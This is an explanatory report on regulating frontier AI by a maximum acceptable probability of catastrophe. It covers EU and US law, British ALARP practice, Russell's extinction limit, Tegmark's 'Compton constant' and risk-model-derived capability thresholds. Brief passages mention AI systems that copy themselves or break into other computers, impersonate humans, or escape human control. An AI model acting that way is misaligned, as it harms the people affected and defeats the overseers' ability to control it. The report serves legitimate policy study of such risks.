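# Can effective AI regulation be defined as a maximum acceptable risk?

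## What it means to regulate by a risk limit

A risk limit is the highest acceptable probability that an activity will cause harm of a given severity. Regulators set such limits for aircraft, nuclear plants, shipping and rocket launches. Some researchers want governments to do the same for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the strict version of the proposal, AI regulation counts as effective only if it keeps the risk of catastrophe below a stated limit, and a developer must prove that it is below the limit before it proceeds.

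Lawmakers have already written "acceptable" risk, or something close to it, into AI law without attaching a number. *Article 9* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risk until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". It also requires testing against "probabilistic thresholds" but gives no figures. Developers of the most advanced models can sign a voluntary code. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, they commit to proceed only if the risk is acceptable under criteria they write and justify themselves, and their risk estimates can be as loose as "moderate" or "critical".

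California and New York have not set a clear risk limit either. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. It specifies how severe the harm must be, but not how likely. New York's original RAISE Act barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* noted that the meaning of "unreasonable" remained open. Legislators then removed the ban in the amended Act, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports.

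### What a limit has to specify

In this report, risk means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, over a stated period. The definition in the European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the AI Act is nearly the same but omits the period. The period matters because a limit such as 10⁻⁹, the US aviation limit for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing, is meaningless without "per flight-hour".

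Risk limits are usually stated as powers of ten. A risk of 10⁻⁶ a year is one in a million, and 10⁻⁴ is one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher. An annual limit allows a larger cumulative risk over many years. Suppose a regulator allows each developer a 10⁻⁴ chance per year of causing some catastrophe. If that chance stays constant and the years are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe in n years is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ. Over 50 years that is about 0.5 per cent, or one in 200. With ten such developers, the exponent becomes 500 and the probability rises to almost 5 per cent. A regulator who wants a limit of one in ten thousand a year for the whole industry would have to limit each of the ten to about one in a hundred thousand.

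The same arithmetic applies when a regulator splits a limit by type of accident. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American rocket launches. The rules once limited the risks from debris, toxic release and blast to 30 × 10⁻⁶ each, or 90 × 10⁻⁶ in total. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 × 10⁻⁶ for all three together.

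Several of these choices are awkward for AI. A period of twelve months would suit a company's business cycle, but a terrorist group might need several years to develop a biological weapon, in which case the deaths would not be counted. The limit probably has to cover harm anywhere in the world, since developers sell their services everywhere. Someone must also decide which causal chains count. Koessler and colleagues suggest, as one option, including harm caused by malicious users and excluding harm to workers displaced by AI.

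A risk limit also needs a baseline. Cyberattacks happen without AI, so a limit on them would normally apply to marginal risk, the risk an AI system adds to what would exist without it. Koessler and colleagues want that increase measured in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. It is less clear whether the baseline should be a world with no advanced AI or one in which competitors have released similar models. If companies may include their rivals' expected releases in the baseline, each can use its rivals' recklessness to excuse its own.

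### Limits on compute, capability and risk

Many of the thresholds now in use for AI are not risk limits. A compute threshold, for example, is an amount of computation used to train a model. California's law applies above 10²⁶ operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. Developers can measure compute easily and forecast it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to harm. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

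A capability threshold is a level of ability at which extra safeguards become necessary, for instance the ability to give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Developers check for it with model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies based on such thresholds by mid-2024. But how much harm follows from an ability also depends on how many people want to misuse it, what they can do on their own, and how well society has prepared. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats capability scores as inputs to a risk estimate and argues against using them as a substitute for one.

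A risk limit is defined in terms of the harm itself. It might state that a model must not raise the chance of criminals using it to cause a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Such a limit is much closer to what the public cares about than a capability threshold is, but much harder to measure. The two terms are sometimes confused. OpenAI's 2023 policy used "risk thresholds" for what these definitions would call capability thresholds, since they did not specify a likelihood of harm.

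### One death and many deaths

Safety regulators measure fatal risk in two ways. Individual risk is the chance that a particular person, often a hypothetical member of an exposed group, dies from the activity in a year. Societal risk concerns events that kill many people at once. In its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treated societal risk as the relationship between the frequency of an event and the number of people affected. The guidance was for inspectors of hazardous chemical sites, and HSE has since withdrawn it.

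The distinction is essential for AI catastrophes. Suppose an event that would kill everyone on Earth has an annual probability of one in a million. Each person's individual risk from it is then one in a million a year, about the same as the risk of death that HSE attributes to electricity. A measure of individual risk alone therefore doesn't distinguish human extinction from fatal electrical accidents.

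Regulators capture the difference with an F-N diagram. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people. An installation's estimated risks form a falling curve, and the limit is a line that the curve must stay below. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by the regulator HSE, sets one point on such a line. It classes the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The criterion comes from the case of Canvey Island, a cluster of installations on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger there, and ministers judged the danger just tolerable after improvements.

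HSE's inspectors assumed a slope of −1 through that point, so an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer, which gives a limit of one in 50,000 a year for 500 deaths or more. Extended to eight billion deaths, the line reaches about one in 800 billion a year. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell offers a figure of one in 100 million to one in a billion for extinction. If he means a yearly figure, the extended line is some 800 to 8,000 times stricter. HSE would not endorse extending the line this far, since it holds the criterion directly applicable only to major industrial installations and doubts that it is valid even for burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

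Many regulators outside AI limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year, but limits for accidents that kill many people vary widely. For an accident killing 1,000 people, a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found acceptable frequencies ranging from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year, a hundred-thousand-fold difference. AI regulators therefore have no standard figure to copy. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a workshop where experts said that any answer to "how safe is safe enough?" contains value judgements, and that a precise-looking probability can conceal them.

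### ALARP and its two limits

A single limit divides risks into allowed and forbidden ones. British practice uses two limits with a zone between them. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set out this scheme for nuclear power stations and extended it to other major industrial risks, though not always with the same numbers.

Above the upper limit, a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. HSE suggests setting this limit at an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. The lower limit is 1 in a million for both groups, and below it regulators would not usually ask for further safety measures. Between the limits, a risk is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more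 than it is worth.

An ordinary cost-benefit test rejects a measure once its costs exceed its benefits. Under ALARP, the operator must adopt the measure unless its costs are grossly disproportionate to its benefits, and must show that they are. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two clear cases. Spending a million pounds to spare five employees bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. For cases in between, the withdrawn chemical-site guidance compared the ratio of cost to benefit with a cut-off, above which the operator could reject the measure. It valued one statistical death avoided at about £1.65 million in 2008, so a measure costing £5 million per death avoided has a ratio of about three. The guidance put the minimum permissible cut-off at one and mentioned a suggested maximum of ten, with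 the cut-off rising as the risk nears the upper limit. An operator could therefore have to adopt a measure with a ratio of three if the risk were near the top of the zone, but not if it were near the bottom. HSE admitted that it was unclear how the cut-off should rise.

The upper limit seldom determines what firms must do. HSE wrote that its limits "rarely bite" and are not "rigid benchmarks". In 1999/2000 the death rate in British construction was one in 21,438 workers, about a twentieth of the upper limit. The pressure on firms came mainly from their duty to follow good practice, whatever the estimated risk.

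Legal scholars have looked to ALARP to give "acceptable" a clearer meaning in EU AI regulation. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, a critique of the Commission's draft, called the draft's approach unworkable and argued for adding reasonableness and cost-benefit considerations. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* links the phrase "acceptable residual risk" directly to ALARP. Under such a reading, a developer would know when it may stop adding safeguards, but somebody would still have to choose the upper limit.

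### Prescribing a measure or a result

A rule that machines must have a guard over their moving parts prescribes a measure, which an inspector can check by looking, without estimating a probability. A rule that the yearly risk of death must stay below one in 10,000 prescribes a result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. ALARP also prescribes a result, though not a numerical one, and HSE usually judges compliance by comparing the firm's precautions with recognised good practice. Where a technology is too new for good practice to exist, inspectors weigh the risk against the cost of reducing it. They would presumably have to do this often for frontier AI.

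Koessler and colleagues see an advantage in prescribing results for AI, because the technology changes so fast that a fixed list of safeguards can become obsolete, while a risk limit allows the safeguards to change. But a risk limit is harder to enforce. The regulator has to check whether each company's risk estimate is sound, and may need to produce its own, since a company that wants to proceed has a strong incentive to underestimate the risk.

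### Three readings of the proposal

The proposal to regulate AI by a maximum acceptable risk can mean three things:

- The limit as a standard of success: regulation is effective if the risk from the whole industry stays below the number. This is a test of the government's work and places no duty on any company.
- The limit as a compliance test: a developer may proceed only if it shows that its own estimated risk is below the number. Touzet and colleagues sketch one version, in which developers model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with a preset limit before they certify deployment.
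- The limit as a basis for simpler rules: regulators start from the number, work out which capabilities would push risk above it and which safeguards would bring it back down, and write rules about those capabilities and safeguards. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set capability thresholds in this way, with the number as one consideration among several.

A regulator can use a risk limit to judge whether its policy succeeds without making each developer prove that it meets the limit. A transport ministry, for example, may call its policy a failure if deaths per billion kilometres are too high, but it doesn't ask drivers to prove their own probability of killing someone. It relies on speed limits, licences and breath tests, and then checks whether the death rate has fallen.

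The standard of success and the compliance test can also give different results, because the first depends on the actual risk and the second on the risk a developer can show on paper. Ten developers could each pass a test set at 10⁻⁴ a year and together pose nearly ten times the risk that an industry-wide limit of 10⁻⁴ allows. All ten could also pass with wrong estimates. And a developer whose model is safe enough could fail for lack of evidence, which supporters of the test may well see as its purpose.

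A government that adopts the risk limit only as a standard of success, and not as a compliance test, still needs an estimate of the industry's total risk. It cannot measure the risk of catastrophe by counting past events, as a ministry does with road deaths, because the catastrophes in question have not happened. If the true chance of an AI catastrophe were 1 per cent a year, ten years would still pass without one about 90 per cent of the time, and the regulation would appear successful throughout. The government can make the estimate itself and use it to revise its rules over time, which tolerates more error than a yes-or-no decision about a single model.

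## The case for making developers prove they are below a fixed number

The best-known advocate of the compliance test is Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the standard university textbook on AI. He wants to require companies to get regulators' approval before they deploy an AI system. To get approval, a company would have to show that the chance of its system causing human extinction is below about one in 100 million a year.

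### How Russell arrived at the number

Russell argued that developers should bear the burden of proof before he attached a number to it. His written testimony to the US Senate in July 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023), listed nuclear power, aircraft, medicines and sandwiches among the risky products that governments regulate reasonably well. Providers of these products must show that they meet set safety criteria before selling them. "If that's not possible, so be it," he wrote. He called for licences for AI providers and the immediate removal from the market of any system that copies itself or breaks into other computers. But he admitted that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit exactly the systems that pose an existential risk.

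A numerical limit avoids part of that problem. A regulator can state how unlikely extinction must be without describing the dangerous systems, and the developer has to work out whether its system meets the limit. By December 2025, Russell had put the acceptable chance of extinction between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He reasoned in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* that if society accepts a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be lower still.

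He repeated the lenient end of that range, "one in 100 million chance per year", in a January 2026 webinar. According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), he would allow higher probabilities for lesser harms. For example, an AI system that impersonates a human once a month might be acceptable.

AI companies reply that they don't know how to comply with any requirement on risk, and that governments therefore should not impose one. Russell thinks nobody would accept this argument from the builders of nuclear power stations or aeroplanes. He imagines an aviation industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers. The birds sometimes eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean, and the companies tell the regulator that they can't guarantee anything because they don't know how the birds work. He concludes that training enormous, opaque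 models may be the wrong way to build AI for high-stakes uses.

If he is right about that, a limit of one in 100 million would at first amount to a ban on the most capable models. Stellar Moments notes that quantitative risk assessment is impossible while nobody understands how language models work, so a developer could meet the limit only by learning to build models it understands.

After reports in June 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, Russell wrote an article for the Guardian warning that unsafe systems could become cyber weapons before governments caught up. In *Will it take a ‘Chernobyl-scale disaster’ for us to regulate AI?*, the news site Ainauten presented his article as a call for compulsory licences, which would match what he asked of the Senate three years earlier.

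### Is AI 100,000 times too dangerous?

Russell also said in the December 2025 interview that current AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". His interviewer had collected company leaders' estimates of the probability that AI causes catastrophic harm to humanity: 25 per cent from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20 per cent from Elon Musk and 10 per cent from Sundar Pichai of Google.

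These estimates give the cumulative chance that the catastrophe ever happens, or happens within a period the speaker doesn't specify, whereas Russell's limit is annual. Dividing Pichai's 10 per cent by one in 100 million gives a factor of ten million, well above Russell's own claim, but the division is meaningful only if both numbers cover the same period. If a cumulative probability P builds up at a constant rate over T years, the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

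Two more recent estimates do specify a period, which is ten years in both cases. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction in that time at more than 10 per cent, according to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, put it at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*.

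| Person | Estimate | Yearly risk if spread over 10 years | Yearly risk if spread over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sundar Pichai | 10%, no period | 1.0% | 0.11% |
| Elon Musk | 20%, no period | 2.2% | 0.22% |
| Dario Amodei | 25%, no period | 2.8% | 0.29% |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% in ten years | over 1.0% | – |
| Alex Turner | one in three in ten years | 4.0% | – |

A yearly risk of 0.1 per cent is 100,000 times Russell's limit of one in 100 million, and 1 per cent is a million times that limit. Russell's claim is therefore correct if one spreads Pichai's 10 per cent over ten to a hundred years and uses the lenient end of Russell's range. With the other estimates, or a limit of one in a billion, the risk from AI exceeds the limit by even more than Russell said.

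Even in the same units, the comparison has weaknesses. Amodei was talking about catastrophic harm, which is broader than extinction. Russell's sentence is about "our AI systems", but the estimates are mostly about systems that nobody has built yet. The estimates are also personal judgements. Franzen, who reported Hubinger's figure, is much less worried about extinction than about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

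Still, the gap is so large that the estimates could be badly wrong and AI would exceed Russell's limit anyway. If Hubinger overestimates the risk a thousandfold, the yearly risk is about one in 100,000, which is a thousand times the limit. AI meets the limit only if Hubinger's estimate is at least a million times too high. Some people believe it is, and a regulator would need a way to settle that disagreement that doesn't depend on whose opinion it trusts.

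### What people mean by "like a nuclear plant"

Some people want AI companies to follow the nuclear industry without asking for a numerical risk limit. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error", an approach he thinks no longer works. He wants layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that inevitable human error "does not open a door to disaster" (quoted in *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, Hürriyet Daily News). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage.

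Robinson's quoted proposals concern how a laboratory works, and an inspector could check for backups and planning without estimating any probability. Khanna (2026), a US congressman, has called for a federal agency, like those for nuclear power and aircraft, that would certify models before release, with criminal penalties for companies that release uncertified ones. This is close to Russell's approval system, but Khanna's agency would certify that a model has containment measures, including a kill switch, and he named no acceptable probability of disaster. So one can agree with Russell about approval before deployment and still reject the risk limit.

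### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, starts from a different nuclear precedent. Before the Trinity test of July 1945, the first atomic bomb explosion, physicists considered whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that the physicist Arthur Compton later recalled approving the test after calculating the odds of a runaway fusion reaction at slightly less than one in three million.

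Tegmark and three of his students define the "Compton constant", named after the physicist Arthur Compton, as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark wants companies trying to build such an AI to calculate this probability before releasing it, because "it's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". If several companies did so and broadly agreed on the result, he expects governments would find the political will for a global safety regime.

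His own estimate of the risk from a highly advanced AI is 90 per cent, which is 2.7 million times the risk that Compton accepted. It came from calculations about whether people could keep control of a system much more capable than themselves, so it depends on what he and his students assumed about such systems.

Compton's one in three million was for a single test. Under Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year, humanity would take about 33 years to accumulate the same risk. So Russell's limit is stricter, though perhaps by less than the two numbers suggest. Physicists in Compton's case could use the energy a fusion reaction releases and loses to calculate whether it would sustain itself in air, but nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system would escape control.

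### Affirmative safety

Russell and Tegmark say little about how a regulator would run such a scheme. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail. It proposes that regulators name categories of risk and set an acceptable probability for each. A developer would then have to present positive evidence, not just a failure to find danger, that its activities keep the risks below those limits during both development and deployment.

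Wasil and colleagues take the need for positive evidence partly from the physicist Richard Feynman, who investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen hot gas eroding the shuttle's seals on earlier flights. Managers treated the damage as tolerable because those flights had landed safely, but Feynman thought it showed that they didn't understand the equipment. Wasil and colleagues similarly argue that years of using AI without a catastrophe are weak evidence of safety if nobody understands why one hasn't happened. They therefore want developers to submit evidence about a model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and about the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans.

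The limits that they offer as illustrations range from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000:

- One in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation, or for an unprecedented concentration of power.
- One in 10,000 for a widespread increase in discrimination, or for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions.
- One in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons, for major cyber threats and for AI systems escaping human control.

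They give no time period for any of these limits. If they mean per year, their limit for loss of control is a thousand times higher than Russell's limit for extinction, though loss of control would not necessarily lead to extinction. Unlike their scheme, the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary and sets no acceptable level of risk.

### Why supporters want a limit on the harm itself

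The main argument for a risk limit is that it applies to the harm itself, while compute and capability thresholds are only proxies for it. A limit also gives regulators a common unit for treating different dangers consistently. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies which set separate capability thresholds for persuasion and autonomous action, for example, may tolerate far more risk from one than from the other. Expressing both risks in expected deaths would reveal the imbalance. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone would be enough for this. The limit adds an obligation to act on the estimates, so a company can't ignore an alarming one.

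A company that has spent a fortune on a model will be tempted to conclude that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. If the regulator has fixed the number beforehand, the company can't change it, though it can still argue about the estimate of the model's risk. A standard fixed in advance doesn't have to be a probability. Constantin reports that in October 2026 OpenAI shelved the launch of a model after it failed the company's own safety tests.

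Supporters hope that a risk limit will direct money into safety research. The limit leaves the choice of safeguards to developers, so a company that finds a cheaper way to make a model safe can deploy it sooner. Russell told the Senate that strict requirements would push developers to make AI systems more predictable and controllable. He sees it as an advantage if current methods can't meet a rule, because companies then have a reason to find better ones.

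Regulators have to act before deployment to prevent the very worst outcomes, because making companies pay for the harm they cause is not enough. Russell favours liability as well as regulation. In the webinar he said that liability creates a need for insurance, and insurers then insist on safety. His example was Boeing, which by his account rushed its 737 Max 8 to market and lost about $80 billion after two crashes that killed 346 people. But a company can't compensate anyone if a disaster leaves no survivors. Damages also can't exceed what a company owns, so a developer has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost twice its value or a thousand times its value.

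Supporters put the burden of proof on the developer because the developer builds the system, profits from it and knows the most about it, though critics dispute whether demanding such proof is reasonable. Russell's interviews suggest another reason for a binding rule. He says the heads of the main AI companies would like to stop racing but can't do so alone, because rivals would overtake them and investors would replace them. A limit that applies to every company would remove that excuse.

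### Where the number could come from

All these arguments would work equally well for a limit of one in 10,000 or one in 100 billion. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators have set acceptable risk levels in three ways: by looking at the risks people already accept, by copying other industries, and by weighing costs against benefits.

For a world population of about 8 billion, expected deaths are a simple way to compare the candidates:

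| Yearly chance of extinction | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (10⁻²) | 80 million |
| 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | 80,000 |
| 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) | 8,000 |
| 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) | 80 |
| 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | 8 |

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who has joined the scientific advisory panel of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, reasons this way about the institute's work. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he notes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

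To set limits, regulators have studied the risks that people already accept in everyday activities such as driving. A common limit on an individual's risk of death is one in a million a year. If AI regulators copied it, they would accept 8,000 expected deaths a year from extinction alone. But drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, and no car crash can kill everybody. US nuclear regulators used a variant of this method when they required that the risk of death from reactor accidents stay below 0.1 per cent of certain other risks that Americans face. They also compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. AI has no obvious competitor that offers similar benefits.

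Russell derives his limit from nuclear power, and both steps of the derivation are weak. He starts from a meltdown risk of one in ten million a year, then makes extinction 10 to 100 times less likely than that. Wasil and colleagues cite a US requirement that core damage, roughly what people call a meltdown, must be rarer than once in 10,000 years, which is a thousand times laxer than Russell's starting figure. If he had started from that requirement and kept the second step the same, his limit would have been between one in 100,000 and one in a million a year.

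His second step errs the other way, because a factor of 10 to 100 is very small for the difference between a meltdown and the end of humanity. Suppose a meltdown would kill 1,000 people. Extinction would kill 8 million times as many, so under the proportional rule that British inspectors use, it would have to be 8 million times less likely. Applied to his own figure of one in ten million, that gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁴ a year. The analogy with nuclear power can therefore support any limit between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴, with Russell's 10⁻⁸ near the middle.

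Existing limits for large accidents don't narrow the range much. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British standard for transporting dangerous substances that treats a frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year as unacceptable and 10⁻⁶ as acceptable. A Swiss standard for fixed installations and tunnels sets these limits at 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹. A risk the British standard accepts could be a thousand times the level the Swiss standard treats as unacceptable. Some of the difference may come from what each standard covers, since a national transport network is much bigger than a tunnel.

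Dutch nuclear regulators limit how often accidents may happen, and the limit falls faster than the number of deaths rises. An accident that kills 10 × N people may happen at most 10⁻⁵/N² times a year. For 1,000 deaths, N is 100 and the limit is 10⁻⁹. For 8 billion deaths, the limit is about 1.6 × 10⁻²³, which is so low that no conceivable evidence could show that any technology meets it.

Few regulators have tried to derive a limit systematically from costs and benefits. Maritime regulators came closest. They used aviation's revenue as a measure of its social benefit, divided it by the number of deaths aviation causes, and applied the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because a fundamental scientific discovery may bring its developer little revenue. But they think AI's benefits may be so unlike those of other industries that regulators will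 have to use some form of cost-benefit analysis.

A simple version of the calculation values each death avoided at about £1.65 million, the figure in the withdrawn British guidance for chemical sites. Tightening the limit from one in a million to one in 100 million would avoid 7,920 expected deaths a year, worth about £13 billion. That is small beside AI investment. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports that analysts expected more than $600 billion of capital spending on AI in the United States in 2026 alone. But the £13 billion covers only the benefits of a stricter limit. The cost could be much higher if the only way to comply is to give up the most capable models.

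### What growth is worth

The economist Charles Jones modelled this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, AI speeds up economic growth but brings a yearly chance of extinction, and he asks how much of that risk people should accept for the extra growth. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

A one-off version of the problem shows why. Suppose people value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. AI would multiply their consumption by ten, about the increase in world output that Russell told the Senate general-purpose AI could bring. It would also kill everyone with probability p.

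If the value of consumption grows with its logarithm, a year of life is worth 6 without AI and 6 + ln 10, or about 8.3, with it. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − p) × 8.3 is greater than 6, so people should accept any p up to 28 per cent. If extra consumption loses its value faster, so that a year with k times as much consumption is worth 7 − 1/k, then a year with AI is worth 6.9 and the acceptable risk falls to 13 per cent. Even unlimited wealth would raise it only to one in seven. Jones also found that people should accept more risk if AI would lengthen their lives, because additional years don't lose their value the way additional consumption does.

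A fairly cautious version of the cost-benefit approach permits a one-off extinction risk of 13 per cent, more than ten million times Russell's yearly limit of one in 100 million. For unlimited wealth to justify no more than a one in 100 million risk, people would have to value a year of life at an absurd 100 million times their yearly consumption.

The one-off version assumes that people must take AI now or never have it. If they can wait, and waiting makes AI safer, they may do better to delay. For someone with 40 years left to live, under the cautious assumptions above, getting AI immediately with a 10 per cent chance of extinction is worth 0.9 × 6.9 × 40, or about 248. Waiting D years and getting it with a 1 per cent chance is worth 6D + 0.99 × 6.9 × (40 − D), which is greater than 248 for any D up to almost 30 years. So someone who would accept a 13 per cent risk if there were no alternative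 should be willing to wait decades to reduce the risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

This supports a strict limit only up to a point. The same person should be willing to wait less than three hours to reduce the risk from one in a million to one in 100 million. The interests of people alive today justify a long delay at the levels of risk that Hubinger and Turner describe, but give hardly any reason to prefer Russell's number to one a hundred times larger.

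Future generations provide a much better reason. If the yearly chance of extinction is constant at one in a million, humanity has a 63 per cent chance of dying out within a million years. At one in 100 million, the chance is about 1 per cent. Whether that reduction justifies the cost depends on how much the lives of people who don't exist yet should count, and regulators have not agreed on that. Koessler and colleagues also think it prudent to allow for uncertainty by adding a larger margin of safety when the harm is more serious and harder to reverse, and extinction is the extreme case of both.

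### Who could choose the number

At the moment, AI companies choose the maximum acceptable risk. Each time a company releases a model, it accepts some risk on behalf of everyone else, usually without saying how much. According to Bove, Russell called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". Koessler and colleagues similarly conclude that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the limit, and better incentives, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

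A regulator could consult the public first, as US nuclear regulators did when they set their safety goals in the 1980s. Existing polls on AI are of limited help. Stellar Moments mentions polls in which people express serious concern about AI's effects on jobs and children and about building superintelligent systems, but a person can be very concerned and still have no view on whether a one-in-a-million risk is acceptable. A useful survey would have to explain what small probabilities mean, tell people what they might gain from AI, and ask whether they would rather wait.

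Even a well-informed national vote would leave out most of the people at risk. The United States has about 340 million inhabitants, some 4 per cent of the world's population. If an American regulator counted only American lives, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction each year would amount to 340 expected deaths a year instead of 8,000. In an ordinary cost-benefit test, that regulator would tolerate about 24 times as much risk as one that counted everyone.

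## The case for using risk limits only to guide simpler rules

A regulator can choose a risk limit without testing every model against it. Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI recommend that companies set a risk limit, use it to choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. They consider risk limits the ideal test in theory, but think risk estimates are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision. A developer would have to show what its model can do and which safeguards it has, without having to prove how likely a catastrophe is.

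American nuclear regulators already do something similar. They use their safety goals to judge whether nuclear plants in general need a new requirement.

### Working back from the limit to a rule

Koessler and colleagues' main example is a model that could give terrorists instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Their procedure has three steps, illustrated below with invented figures.

1. **Set the risk limit.** Suppose the regulator decides that a model may add at most one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack.
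2. **Build a risk model.** Experts map the path from the model to the harm. They might divide an attack into five stages: having the idea, acquiring the organism, multiplying it, preparing it for use and releasing it. Suppose that five groups try each year and that, without AI, each group has a one in ten chance of getting through each stage. A group then succeeds with probability 10⁻⁵, and the yearly risk from all five is about 5 × 10⁻⁵.
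3. **Find the capability that would break the limit.** Suppose the AI helps only with acquiring the organism. If it raises the success rate at that stage from 10 to 30 per cent, the yearly risk triples to 15 × 10⁻⁵. The increase is exactly one in 10,000, so the capability threshold is a 30 per cent success rate.

The same calculation shows how good the safeguards must be. A model that raises the success rate to 50 per cent would add a risk of two in 10,000, twice the limit. The developer could release it only with safeguards that stop at least half of the groups from getting its help.

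From then on, the developer needs only to test the model's abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one such test, in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare their success rates. The developer may go ahead if novices with the model succeed less than 30 per cent of the time, and must otherwise add safeguards.

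A risk limit can also make the rules more lenient. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly ask whether a model's capabilities could cause large-scale harm and pay little attention to how likely that harm is. A company that ignores likelihood may set thresholds that are too strict, for instance when the people who might misuse the model have no access to it.

The weak point is the risk model. If the example assumed 50 groups instead of five, the threshold would fall from 30 to 12 per cent. If it assumed only one group, even an AI model that made acquisition certain would stay within the limit. A complete risk model would also have to include every other path to disaster. Koessler and colleagues think this is so difficult for a general-purpose technology that companies should start with a few key scenarios, but then the limit doesn't cover the risk from the other scenarios.

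### Why the limit should inform and not determine

Koessler and colleagues want the risk limit to be one consideration among several when companies set capability thresholds and when they decide about a particular model, mainly because risk estimates are poor. AI has caused few serious incidents to learn from, so estimates rest on modelling and expert judgement. Researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail, and some dangers may not have occurred to anyone. The necessary information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on how many people want to carry out an attack.

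Errors also multiply along a chain of estimates. If experts estimate double the true chance of success at each of an attack's five stages, their estimate for the whole attack is 32 times too high. A test of one ability avoids most of these errors, and Koessler and colleagues judge the results of such tests to be significantly less uncertain than risk estimates.

But the 30 per cent threshold came from the same chain of estimates, so the errors are still there. The regulator makes those estimates only once, though, when it writes the rule, rather than each time a company wants to release a model. This is an advantage because experts can take their time over the estimate and publish it, and because no launch depends on the answer, so nobody has an immediate reason to understate the risk.

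Other considerations can partly make up for a bad estimate. Koessler and colleagues mention expert judgement and established principles of safe design, such as having several independent safeguards, dividing power between decision-makers, and building systems that fail gracefully. These principles are useful even if the risk model is wrong.

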